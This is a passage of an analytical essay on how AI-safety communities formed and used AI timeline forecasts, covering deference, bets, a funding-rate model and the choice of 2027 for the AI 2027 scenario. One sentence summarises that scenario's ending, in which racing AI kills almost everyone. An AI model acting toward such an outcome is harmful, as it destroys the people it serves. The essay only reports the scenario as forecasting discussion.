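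That is a sensible date to plan around, but its definition depends on leverage. A person's median for the point of no return will be earlier than their median for economic transformation, and a listener may mistake the difference for a disagreement about technology. In this discussion, a participant who expected the next decade or two to resemble the early years of internet companies found that Kokotajlo expected much the same of the 2030s, until the point of no return. They still differed on substance, since Kokotajlo gave about a 25% chance that nanobots would be taking large parts of the Earth apart by 2030. The participant also rejected the idea of a single threshold and thought the value of intervening declined gradually, so it was generally better to intervene earlier.

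### The dispute over information cascades

Kokotajlo had first described timelines of twenty years or more as "long". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that this made a fairly radical position sound like the default and would mislead people about how much agreement there was. (Cotton-Barratt had drawn his line between "soon" and "later" at twenty years too, but without implying that most people expected AI sooner.)

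Kokotajlo answered that the people he found reasonable had median forecasts between 2 and 40 years away, and that those who said 50 or more were rare among experts on timelines and "pretty silly". Ngo pointed to the most thorough investigation available, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which had a median about 35 years away and gave a 35% chance of more than 50 years. Surveys of machine learning experts gave later dates. Ngo said that Kokotajlo's view might well be reasonable, but that hardly anyone had defended it properly in public, or even in private as far as he knew. Presenting such a view as a consensus made him worry about information cascades, in which people copy one another's conclusions without adding evidence.

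Kokotajlo denied claiming a consensus, and they agreed to give numbers of years instead of using the labels. But he thought that cascades made people's timelines longer on average, at least in their community. He pointed out that those who expected AI within fifteen years often kept quiet or were evasive about their reasons because they feared that spreading the arguments would do harm, and that the public considered early dates crazier than late ones.

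Kokotajlo and Ngo could both be right about different groups. If people with early forecasts hide their arguments, the wider public hears too little from them, as Kokotajlo said. Colleagues who learn the forecast in private without the arguments can do little except defer to it, which was Ngo's concern. Kokotajlo's range of reasonable opinion is also flawed, because if people are dismissed as silly for holding a late date, the remaining experts will agree more than the evidence warrants. Neither suggested that the leverage argument caused a cascade in either direction.

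### What the poll could show

Kokotajlo also cited his own poll as "weak" evidence. He had run it in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a March 2021 post that imagines computers becoming a trillion times faster in 2016. The post describes five things researchers might then have built, including a game-playing network the size of a human brain and a simulation of evolution. He asked readers how likely it was that one of these projects, or a similar one, would have produced transformative AI by the end of 2020. The answer affects timelines because Cotra's model depends heavily on how much computing power transformative AI would need. Her best guess implied an answer of about 50%. Kokotajlo reckoned that a reader who said 80% should have a median of around 2040, about ten years earlier than hers.

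His own answer was 90% (odds of 9:1), down from the 99% (99:1) he said he would have given on his inside view alone. He already thought the difference between these dates mattered a great deal for what people should do. When a reader of the EA Forum version asked whether effective altruists were too slow to change their strategies, he replied that most of the best of them would achieve roughly nothing compared with what they could have, because they were planning for business as usual.

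In the exchange with Ngo, Kokotajlo reported that respondents' inside views were "notably shorter-timelines" than their all-things-considered views. He didn't give averages or the number of respondents, and the only pair of figures he attached to the claim was his own, 99% and 90%. The respondents had chosen to read a long post about fast AI progress, and they saw his 90% before they reached the poll. They also gave a probability for one input to a forecast, not a date.

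The gap could appear even if nobody deferred to anyone else. The poll's instructions excluded peer disagreement from the inside view, along with unknown unknowns and biases. Someone at 99% will lower that figure a little once they consider that they may have overlooked something, and Kokotajlo gave this as one reason for his own lower figure. If people did move toward others' later dates, that would be a cascade only if those others had also been copying.

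The poll also could not have detected the kind of cascade that worried Ngo. A reader who had picked up an early date from colleagues and mistaken it for their own conclusion would have reported it as an inside view. That answer would have widened the gap, and Kokotajlo would have counted the wider gap as a sign that cascades were making timelines longer.

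## 2022: a retracted alarm, a spending model and a survey of deference

In early April 2022, a LessWrong user called on the whole effective altruism movement to change course, in a post now titled *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). The author thought there was a more than 30% chance that AI was 3 to 7 years away from being extremely dangerous. In an earlier, stronger version, the author called it "quite likely" that a "fast takeoff" had begun, with 2 to 5 years to go. The author dropped "fast takeoff", which usually means rapid self-improvement by AI, after readers pointed out that it was the wrong term.

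The evidence was a week's worth of results, including PaLM, a large language model from Google, and two announcements by robotics researchers on Twitter, one of them about SayCan, in which a language model plans a robot's actions. The copy of the post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022), also lists OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. The author thought these systems supplied many of the parts for a real-world version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. The author expected that combining them would almost certainly fail at first, but gave it a better than 30% chance of working after about five years of research by many groups.

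The author only hinted at the technical case, saying that a full version would give irresponsible readers a research plan. Readers who accepted the date therefore had to defer mostly to the author's judgment. The author advised people without a strong view of their own not to update much, except on how many others agreed. But when a post is popular, it is hard to tell who had agreed independently.

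Some readers had moved toward early dates long before the April results, for specific reasons. A machine learning researcher wrote that fifteen years earlier they had expected AI in 60 to 90 years. AlphaGo led them to shorten that to 40 to 60 years, and the language model GPT-2 to 15 to 30. The continued success of larger models then led them to put 80% probability on 2 to 15 years. The April results reinforced this view but did not surprise them.

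### Keeping the forecast and withdrawing the plan

The author wanted AI experts to persuade one another to support restrictions on computing power, and effective altruists to switch as a group to helping those experts. He or she named Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead the funder Open Philanthropy, as someone who might raise the alarm, and dismissed the danger of crying wolf, arguing that the effects of AI would be obvious within three years even without a catastrophe.

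Commenters criticized the plan more than the date. One who spent time around the movement's leaders feared the movement would use up its influence on a campaign with no real chance of working. Another expected governments to respond to a successful alarm with hasty bans, mainly to show they were doing something. A third wrote that crying wolf is always a danger, and that a forecast of "big changes" was too vague to check.

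On April 10, the author withdrew the call for an alarm and apologized for a rash post written in exasperation. The author now thought that an alarm was unlikely to produce the careful, coordinated effort needed, and that it wasn't clear AI built in this way would quickly improve itself. The write-up at Marginal Revolution joked that LessWrong is one of the few places where people can be shamed for not being Bayesian enough, which slightly misses what happened, because the author stood by the probabilities and withdrew only the recommendation.

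Participants in the discussion also separated the two in other ways. One commenter put the 3-to-7-year scenario at about 10% and thought effective altruism organizations should still give most of their attention to later dates. The author answered that international coordination would have to start as soon as possible even if 15 years remained. This is the urgency argument, which rests more on how long coordination takes than on how likely early AI is. Someone else proposed what they called a "probably-silly" trade, in which people with long timelines would work on short-timeline projects for three years and, if the world survived, the others would then work on long-timeline projects for fifteen. The proposal follows the logic of doing the early list first, though the person who suggested it doubted that anyone could settle the details.

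### What the moving forecast and the bets could show

One commenter objected that predictions on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, had barely moved. Another replied that the median date for AGI had moved from 2043 to 2039 in a week. This commenter explained that Metaculus gives recent predictions more weight, so on a question with 298 forecasters, about 18 new predictions (roughly the square root of 298) can change the result substantially, and nearly that many had come in. A third commenter called the number "basically a poll" that gave no extra weight to people with good forecasting records, and thought it would have meant little even if it hadn't changed.

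So the shift came from new forecasts by a small group, who might have been responding to the AI results, to the post or to one another. The level of the forecast is more informative here than its movement, and it shows that the alarm was less extreme than its reception suggests. Metaculus users were giving about a 25% chance of AGI before April 2029, close to the author's 30%, although a question with a stricter definition had dates about a decade later.

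In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, two skeptics, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), offered to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of seven milestones would be reached by the start of 2026. The milestones included scores above 80% on every part of a broad knowledge test, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a robot that could reliably unload a dishwasher. They offered even odds for 2026, or odds of three to one in their own favor for a deadline of 2030. The alarm's author took the 2026 bet and called the offer a better example of constructive dialogue than the original post.

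Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. This is good evidence that AI progressed faster than two informed skeptics expected, but weaker evidence that the alarm was right. One critic noted at the time that the bets paid off on average only for someone at least 50% sure the milestones would be met by 2026, or 75% sure by 2030, so a person who gave early danger a 30% chance had no obvious reason to take them. Barnett later judged that the bet was bad even for someone who expected AI late, partly because the milestones were easier than they looked. On the knowledge test, for instance, random guessing scores 25%. The alarm's window of 3 to 7 years runs until April 2029.

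### Whether early scenarios are hopeless or neglected

The alarm's author assumed that people could still do something about AI that was a few years away. A machine learning academic at Cambridge was less sure. In *AI x-risk reduction*, a 2021 post, he had explained why he chose a university over an AI company. He estimated that an academic could produce about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry. Training researchers takes time to have an effect, and he accepted that a person who was very confident of short timelines might do better in industry. But he was pessimistic about humanity's chances if timelines were short, and wrote that "we have more leverage if timelines are longer".

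He returned to the subject in September 2022, a year into the job. He wrote that it was a mistake to focus on the timelines that seemed most likely without asking where work would help most and where it was scarce. Cotton-Barratt had argued from the same principle in 2015, but the academic suspected that it favored working on later scenarios instead. If AI came soon, people might simply be doomed. He also thought that the early scenarios might already have many people working on them, because so many were making the mistake of planning for the most likely date.

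A commenter replied that people will eventually do far more work if AI comes late. On this view, where attention goes now doesn't matter much. Suppose a field does a steady 100 units of work a year, and for the next five years directs 80 of them at AI that arrives in five years and 20 at AI that arrives in twenty. The early scenario gets 400 units by its deadline. The late one gets 100 in the first five years and 1,500 in the next fifteen, for a total of 1,600, or four times as much. The gap is wider if some of the work for the early scenario also helps in the late one.

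The commenter's own figure was much higher than four. They wrote that if the community kept growing at its current pace, it might do almost 1,000 times as much work in twenty years as in five. That would take growth of about 57% a year for two decades, enough to turn 300 researchers into 2.6 million. Overall, the commenter guessed that each decade of delay would divide the value of work by 20 because of crowding and double it because the problem would become easier to work on, a net penalty of 10. Someone else cited Cotton-Barratt's report and guessed a penalty of 3 to 5.

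The choice between those guesses can change which scenario gets most of the effort. If someone gives early AI a 20% chance and otherwise expects it a decade later, the early scenario gets less than half of the effort with a penalty of 3, but 71% with a penalty of 10.

The worry about hopelessness does not arise under Cotton-Barratt's assumption, because an extra unit of work always counts for more when less has been done, however remote success is. The commenter also considered a log-normal distribution, which is a bell-shaped spread of probability over the orders of magnitude of work that a solution might require. In this case, extra work becomes more valuable as work accumulates until the chance of success reaches Φ(−σ), and less valuable after that. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the difficulty. That chance is about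 1% if one standard deviation is a factor of ten, and about 14% if it is a factor of three.

If the problem is equally hard in both scenarios, work can be worth more in the late scenario only if the early one lies below that point. The commenter was therefore roughly right that the academic's position required either a chance of success well under 1% in early scenarios or an unusually precise idea of how hard the problem is. Someone could hold either view, but believing that we are probably doomed if AI comes soon is not enough, because with a 5% chance of success, work on early scenarios would usually still have more leverage.

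### A model of how fast to spend

In October 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes from advanced AI, published a much more detailed model. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) asked how quickly funders should spend their money. Citing Kokotajlo, they said the question was pressing partly because AGI might be less than ten years away.

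The model has a single funder who controls all the money that effective altruists have set aside for AI risk, which Cook and Corlouer put at $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over the people building AI, and invests the rest. If M is the money, R the stock of research, and x_R and x_I the yearly spending on research and influence, then the rates of change are

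M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

R′ = (x_R)^η × R^α + λR.

Here r is the growth rate of money, initially 20% a year and later 8.5%. The exponent η makes hurried spending less efficient. With the authors' value of 0.3, doubling a year's research budget adds only 23% to that year's progress. The exponent α describes whether existing research makes new research easier or harder, and they set it to zero, so it does neither. Research goes out of date at about 3% a year, so λ is negative. Influence follows a similar equation, but it loses half its value in under three years, and its price rises as more people compete for the attention of AI companies.

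Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness. The chance that AI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. The funder chooses a spending schedule to maximize

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, and d is a discount of 2% a year, mainly for other disasters that would make the work pointless. To enter a timeline, the user gives two dates with their probabilities, such as 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2030, and the program fits a curve through them.

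According to the model, the funder should spend these average shares of its money each year from 2022 to 2030. "Difficulty" covers both the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately (25%, 10% or 4%) and how steeply preparedness raises that chance.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
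| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending was at most 3% a year, so every cell implied spending more. In the medium case with a 2040 median, the best schedule gave a U about 15% higher than spending a constant 4% a year would.

The results depend on around forty inputs that the user can change. Cook, who supplied the estimates, wrote: "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." A higher discount rate or weaker diminishing returns raises the best rate of spending now, while slower growth in the movement's money lowers it. The authors were surprised to find that the best rate is also higher if funders will get a warning shortly before AGI and can spend some of their remaining money then. In November, Cook added a version that drew nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges. It gave a best fixed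 rate of 4 to 6% a year, much nearer to actual practice than the 35% in the corner of the table.

In the model, a richer funder should also spend a larger share of its money, because it can quickly reach the steep part of the S-curve, while a poorer one should save first. More than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. By the same logic, his bankruptcy was a reason to lower the spending rate.

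### Credence and leverage in the spending model

In the formula for U, the timeline p(t) is the credence. Leverage comes from everything that determines how much an extra dollar would raise Q(t), including the S-curve, the diminishing returns and the decay of old work. Only the timeline changes along a row of the table, and only the leverage changes down a column, so the fall from about 30% to 10% in the medium row comes entirely from credence.

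Much of the credence effect comes from urgency. If AGI arrives in 2030, money saved for 2035 is useless, so a funder who expects early AI should spend faster even if a dollar does no more good in early scenarios than in late ones. The high rates in the first column are therefore not evidence for the leverage argument, although someone who already accepts short timelines could easily mistake them for it.

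The model leaves out the strongest consideration for leverage in Cotton-Barratt's report, which is that other people will do much more work before a late arrival than before an early one. Cook and Corlouer thought that leaving out outside research was probably the model's biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines. They suggested that a user could roughly allow for it with a higher discount rate, which would mean spending sooner.

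Part of the S-curve also counts against Cotton-Barratt's argument. The curve's slope is proportional to Q × (1 − Q), so a unit of preparedness adds nearly three times as much when the chance of success, Q, is 50% as when it is 10%. Work can therefore help least in the least prepared scenario, as the Cambridge academic suspected. The curve assumes that returns to preparedness rise until the chance of success reaches 50%, whereas the commenter who answered the academic expected returns to work to rise only in unusual cases.

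The authors called a plan a "wager" if it favored dates the funder thought less likely. When the median was 2030, they rarely found it best to wager on long timelines. In one exception, the discount rate was low and the chance of success would have been only 0.1% if AGI had arrived at once, but decades of preparation could get the funder to the steep part of the curve. When the median was 2050, wagering on short timelines made sense if research could not make up for a lack of influence, and influence either faded quickly or soon became expensive. The authors called for more study of the wager on short timelines because the opportunity to make it would pass.

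### Where people got their timelines

Anyone who uses the spending model has to enter a timeline. Sam Clarke argued in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that people who had borrowed theirs should say so. Clarke feared that repeating borrowed timelines would make people too confident. Groups of friends might also settle on similar dates without good reason, and people who never discussed how they deferred would have no chance to notice they were doing it badly.

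Clarke's remedy was for people to give the source of their estimate along with the number. For example, someone might say that their median of 2030 came from spending half an hour putting their own figures into Cotra's model, and that they hadn't read enough to know whether they accept its assumptions. Clarke also saw a benefit in different groups doing serious work on different assumptions about timelines. This is a reasonable division of labor, provided the members remember that they are working from an assumption.

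The post included an invitation to take a survey that Kokotajlo had suggested. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong ranked the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. Anyone could take part, so the respondents were probably not typical even of those forums' readers.

The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondents' own inside view, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone further down. The rest included Metaculus and surveys of AI experts, both of which got less weight than the organizers had expected. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

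The organizers put three of the five most-cited people, Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, in one cluster because their views drew on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Yudkowsky in another cluster with MIRI. When Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 that August, anyone who deferred to her had a reason to move theirs too, without reassessing the evidence.

The survey is good evidence that deference was common in this group and that people deferred to a short list of sources. It probably understates how much they deferred, because respondents may have liked to think they had their own view, as one reader pointed out, and the organizers suspected that some of the less-cited sources were themselves deferring to the famous ones. The organizers asked only for names, not about dates, reasons or leverage. Cotra's forecast was much later than Kokotajlo's, so the answers don't show whether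 deference made people's timelines shorter or longer. They also don't show whether people who wanted to prioritize short timelines were more likely to defer to someone who expected them.

One reader of the survey results couldn't remember whether they had claimed an inside view, but admitted that they might have. They wrote that at the time they really had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them. Even when they thought they had their own view, it relied heavily on Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years, although they would have given both less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time. Under Clarke's post, someone else listed the people who had most recently changed their timeline. Matthew Barnett, one of the two skeptics who had offered the bet in April, had pushed it later. Yudkowsky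 and another acquaintance had pushed it earlier, partly through tweets, and the commenter had to guess at these people's reasons.

Another commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told them AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When the commenter asked why, these people said that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter then spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hardly anyone in this chain could explain the reasoning, but about a year later Hassabis turned out to be right.

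## 2023 to January 2025: from a consideration to a planning assumption

Over several years, people had given reasons in forum threads for favoring early or late scenarios. In 2023, someone considering outreach to university and high-school students collected these reasons on the EA Forum in the fullest list of its time. The first reason listed was neglectedness, as it had been for Cotton-Barratt. The author judged the case for focusing on early scenarios to be moderately stronger than the case for late ones, but gave no weights and noted that some people who had read drafts disagreed. Nobody commented on the published version.

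The list gave concrete examples of the advantage of foresight, which Cotton-Barratt's colleagues had put at a factor of about 1.5. In 2023, anyone could reasonably guess who would be the US president in 2024, but not in 2050. The author thought the same was true of which companies would have the money and chips to build transformative AI, how they would train it, and how much it would differ from existing systems.

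A newer point was that work planned for AI arriving early is more often useful if it arrives late than the reverse. Technical safety research, US regulation and oversight of the leading AI companies would help in either case. Starting in local politics to reach national office, or moving abroad to gain citizenship of a country that matters more for AI, might never become useful if AI came soon. The author was unsure about this asymmetry, since research on today's methods could become irrelevant if a new approach replaced them.

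If the asymmetry is real, it can change the answer. In the earlier example, with a 20% credence in early arrival and triple leverage, work for the early scenario scored 0.6 and work for the late one scored 0.8. If work for the early scenario would also do half as much good as work for the late one when AI came late, its score would rise by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to 1.0, higher than the 0.8 for late-scenario work.

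Young people lose the most by focusing on early scenarios. It takes many years to become a professor or a senior official, so a deadline of a few years rules out many of a student's best options, while an experienced person can act now. The author still guessed that beginners could find useful work for early scenarios, for example in operations or communications. The author also listed the field's youth as a reason to focus on early scenarios, because they are more neglected if few experienced people will be available to work on AI that comes soon.

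The author also cautioned that a scenario's danger is a reason to work on it only if the work can change the outcome. The author suggested that a probability of catastrophe is easiest to change when it is near 50%, as in the S-curve of the 2022 spending model. This qualifies the common argument that early scenarios have more leverage because they leave more risk to remove. The argument holds if an early arrival raises the risk from 10% to 40%, but if it raises the risk from 60% to 95%, work may do less good in the early scenario.

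### Five hundred people and two dates

One example on the list shows how far a group's plans can differ from its beliefs. A planner in 2023 has 500 people, thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 2033 or 2043, and wants to divide total effort between the two cases in proportion to their probability. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2033, all 500 people will spend the next decade on the 2043 case, which comes to 5,000 person-years. To give the 2033 case the same effort, the planner must put all 500 people on it for the whole first decade. An outsider would probably conclude that the group expected transformative AI by 2033, although its members think 2043 is just as likely.

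Matching total effort to probability is the best rule under the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt assumed, if the two cases are otherwise alike. Let p be the credence in the early date, E the person-years available before it, and W the person-years available before the late date. If a share s of the effort before the early date goes to the early case, that case gets sE in total and the late case gets W − sE. These match the probabilities when

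s = p × W/E.

In the example W/E is 2, so the early case gets a share of the first decade's effort equal to twice its credence. Other assumptions give different shares:

| Version of the example | Share of first decade spent on early case | Person-years for early case | Person-years for late case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Credence in 2033 is 20% | 40% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
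| Late date is 2038 | 75% | 3,750 | 3,750 |
| Group doubles in 2033 | 100% | 5,000 | 10,000 |

If the group doubles, the early case gets half as much work as the late one, even if everyone focuses on the early case first. A one-in-three credence in the early case would then be enough to justify having everyone work on 2033. The author expected the field to grow.

The formula also treats a year of work in 2040 as a perfect substitute for a year of work in 2025, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose preparing for the 2043 case takes 100 people fifteen years to set up an international regulator. They have to start in 2028, which takes 500 person-years from the 2033 case but still leaves it 90% of the first decade's effort. Now suppose instead that only work done in the first decade can help with the 2043 case, perhaps because the work is training students who need ten years to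 become senior. The 2043 case then gets nothing from the second decade, and the planner should split the group evenly from the start.

The planner also has to stick to the original dates. If by 2030 the evidence points to 2040 or 2050 instead, the same reasoning may lead everyone to plan for 2040, and work on the later scenario may never begin.

### The case for slow projects

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about how to reduce existential risk from AI, thought the field was already neglecting slow work. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he argued that people should also work on what would help if AGI took 20 or 50 years. He gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and put his median at around 2075, because he thought building it would probably take ideas about intelligence that nobody had yet. AI has since advanced much faster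 than someone with those estimates would have expected, but his main argument about strategy doesn't depend on his forecast.

He asked readers to suppose that everyone correctly believes AGI is near. If each funder pays for the few projects at the top of its list without checking what the others fund, fast projects get more money than they can use well and slow ones get none. Ten funders who all put 70% on AGI within ten years might spend nothing on the 30% chance that it takes longer. People then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders see no good ones to support. He suggested raising human intelligence as one such project, in case alignment, making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, is too hard for people as they are.

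Benson-Tilsen was also sure that five years was too little time to solve alignment, and that AGI arriving that soon would therefore kill everyone. He pointed out that this didn't make an early arrival any less likely, but concluded that people with no way to help within five years should stop agonizing over it and work on something that would help in twenty. The Cambridge academic had reasoned similarly in 2022, but only suspected that an early arrival was hopeless.

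He also suspected that people weren't separating "I think AGI comes soon" from a shared commitment to preventing a catastrophe. If so, people who doubted that AGI was close might seem less committed, and would have a reason to keep quiet. He gave no example of this happening. He listed more innocent explanations for all the short timelines he heard too, including that many independent reasons supported them and that the people he had spoken to were an unusual group, which he said they were.

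In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), he said he was still arguing about dates because he thought the field put too much into plans that help if AGI comes within ten years, and too little into plans for later. He therefore wanted to show that AGI within ten years wasn't extremely likely. His arguments were technical, but he made them because he disagreed with the field's priorities, and anyone who disagrees with priorities justified by a date has a reason to dispute the date.

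### Picking a year

In late 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, a post on AI governance compared what to do if AGI came before 2030 with what to do if it came later. A commenter objected to people "having" a timeline of a certain number of years, because the uncertainty called for a distribution. The commenter wrote that moving the median by two years changes the probability of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points. The commenter was especially worried about risky gambles that look good only to someone overconfident about the date.

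One of the post's two authors agreed that large funders should prepare for the whole range of dates. But he thought this was too demanding for a single person or organization, who should instead pick a year and aim to solve their part of the problem by then. This is sensible advice for one person, but whether it works for a whole field depends on how people pick their year. If they all choose the median, nobody prepares for the rest of the distribution, and careers have the same problem as Benson-Tilsen's grants.

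In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, published on December 22, 2024, Nikola Jurkovic gave a median forecast of the end of 2027 for AI that could do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, and said the post would not argue for it. OpenAI had just unveiled its o3 model, and the post was partly meant for readers whose forecasts had changed, although Jurkovic's own had hardly moved.

Jurkovic wrote that the only things that mattered were those that had to be done before AGI, because AGI could do the rest. Jurkovic said that people who planned to spend a year at an unrelated company before applying to an AI company should consider applying right away, and that anyone whose plans assumed AGI was 10 or 20 years off should probably change them or speed them up.

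A median of 2027 leaves half the probability for later years. Jurkovic accepted that some bets on long timelines were worthwhile, but gave them only one sentence and recommended discounting them. Jurkovic based this advice on the forecast alone, without arguing in the post that work does more good in early scenarios.

The leverage argument came up only in the comments, after a reader asked how anyone could affect the outcome if AGI was so close. Jurkovic replied that a near date might make the problem harder to influence but also made it more neglected.

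Many commenters accepted the date and discussed how to plan for it, debating Nvidia stock options at length and whether land would keep its value. One reader offered to bet against superintelligence arriving by the middle of 2029. Jurkovic declined for the time being, partly because it was unclear what money would be worth after superintelligence arrived. A later reviewer rejected the post's premise that long timelines were unlikely, but found the advice "fairly sane & sober" for people who accepted it.

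By February 2026, Jurkovic had moved the median later, to the end of 2029, because AI had affected the real world less in 2025 than Jurkovic had expected. Jurkovic no longer endorsed the original date but wrote that the recommendations still stood. In a note added to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* in November 2026, Jurkovic moved the median back to around the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. A sequel, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), gave a possible median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody intervened to slow progress, and urged people in nontechnical jobs to work toward slowing or pausing AI development within 6 to 12 months.

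Some of these revisions lengthened the forecast and others shortened it, and each had a stated reason based on evidence. That counts against the idea that a preference for working on early scenarios kept this particular forecast short. The advice also depended only loosely on the forecast, since the recommendations stayed the same after a two-year delay.

### When "plausible" is enough

In early January 2025, a researcher at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, asked on LessWrong what the plan was for short timelines. The premise was weaker than Jurkovic's. The researcher called it "plausible" that by 2027 AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company, and argued that even people who expected this later should give it a chance of, say, more than 10%, which was enough to require a plan. Further down, the post gave these dates as a median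 and allowed that such AI might arrive even sooner, so the researcher's own probability was higher than 10%.

A 10% chance is enough to justify having a plan, but it doesn't determine how much of the field's effort should go into that plan. A reader who accepts the plan because of the 10% chance may also remember the median instead.

Hardly any commenters disputed the dates. One reasoned that the arguments for short and long timelines were both speculative, so both were possible and a plan for short timelines was urgent. Another questioned the premise that governments would not react in time. These readers were not typical of AI researchers. When the organizers of a 2024 workshop on AGI polled 138 researchers, 17% expected AGI within 5 years and 37% thought it would take 20 years or more.

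Two participants did distinguish what is likely from what deserves effort. They were discussing a world in which timelines are short and better algorithms let almost anyone train a superintelligence. One argued that people should count this possibility when making predictions but mostly ignore it when making plans, because governing AI in such a world would be close to useless. The other was about 80% confident that the real world was like this, and didn't want to "give up in 80% of cases".

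If effort is divided in proportion to credence multiplied by leverage, a scenario with an 80% credence gets less than half of the effort only if work does less than a quarter as much good there as in the alternative. Ignoring the scenario would require an even larger difference. The first participant did not estimate the difference, and went on to suggest work that would still help, including technical safety research and better protection against dangerous biotechnology.

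## 2025: publishing an early scenario while forecasts moved later

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from a useful coding assistant to far beyond human ability in under three years. AI takes over nearly all coding at the leading company in early 2027, speeds up its own development, and within about a year is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The scenario has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down a little and, with some luck, makes its AI safe. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

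When the story came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The most widely read early scenario in the field therefore placed AGI earlier than either forecaster's median.

### Why the story takes place in 2027

Lifland gave the dates in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since late 2022, and the first draft of *AI 2027*, begun in January 2024, used that year. The authors had a full draft by December 2024. In February 2025, while they were still editing it, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028.

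His main reason was a method that Lifland and Jurkovic developed. It forecasts when AI will master a set of research-engineering tests, then adds time for the gaps between those tests and real work. The same modeling moved Lifland's median earlier instead. Early versions gave earlier dates than he had expected, which helped move his median from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, and the versions published with the scenario moved it to 2031 in April 2025.

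The authors considered setting the whole story a year later. Kokotajlo has said that this would have taken a lot of extra time without changing any of the implications, and that they would have done it if the modeling had made 2027 look implausible. At the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander's own median was later too. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about one chance in five of AI moving at least that fast.

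Lifland gave a similar account in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). The team could easily adjust the computing power figures in a finished draft, but moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the story. They used Kokotajlo's date because he led the project, and Lifland thought it better for one person to have the final say than to write by committee. Lifland later added that he could reasonably have pushed for a year between their two medians.

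The scenario's year was originally Kokotajlo's actual median, and the authors kept it partly for convenience. He had held that median for more than a year before drafting began, which counts against the idea that they picked an early date for effect.

### The most likely year and the most likely story

On the EA Forum in 2026, a reader objected that with medians of 2028 and 2031, the natural choice for the scenario would have been 2029 or 2030, and that using the most likely year instead felt "a bit disingenuous". Lifland answered that it was fine as long as the year fell roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors were transparent about it. They had been fairly transparent. In the first footnote on the scenario's front page, quoted in a comment under *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, they wrote that their median was "somewhat longer"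 and that the story showed "something like our mode".

Someone else in the discussion compared the scenario to a project plan. A person might estimate that a job will take six months, but list only four months of work when asked to write out the steps, because the list leaves out the delays that the estimate allows for. Suppose a project has six steps, each of which usually takes a month but has a one in five chance of taking four. The most likely single sequence of events is that every step goes well and the project takes six months. But there is a 74% chance of at least one delay, and both the median and the most likely total are nine months. A detailed scenario without delays can therefore be more likely than any other detailed scenario and still finish earlier than the median forecast.

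*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review on LessWrong, placed the most likely story at the end of 2027 but the median around 2030 or 2031. The reviewer expected the scenario to look too fast in hindsight because something unlikely would have caused a delay.

The authors also worried about making the story too normal. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every month, even though it has about a 52% chance of happening within two years.

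The reader who had objected was not persuaded, arguing that if delays are normal, AI that arrives in 2027 is arriving faster than expected. This reader also feared that once 2027 had passed, the public would dismiss the authors as always wrong and miss the point of the story. The person who had made the project comparison replied that it could be just as prudent to warn people about a serious risk that might arrive much sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%.

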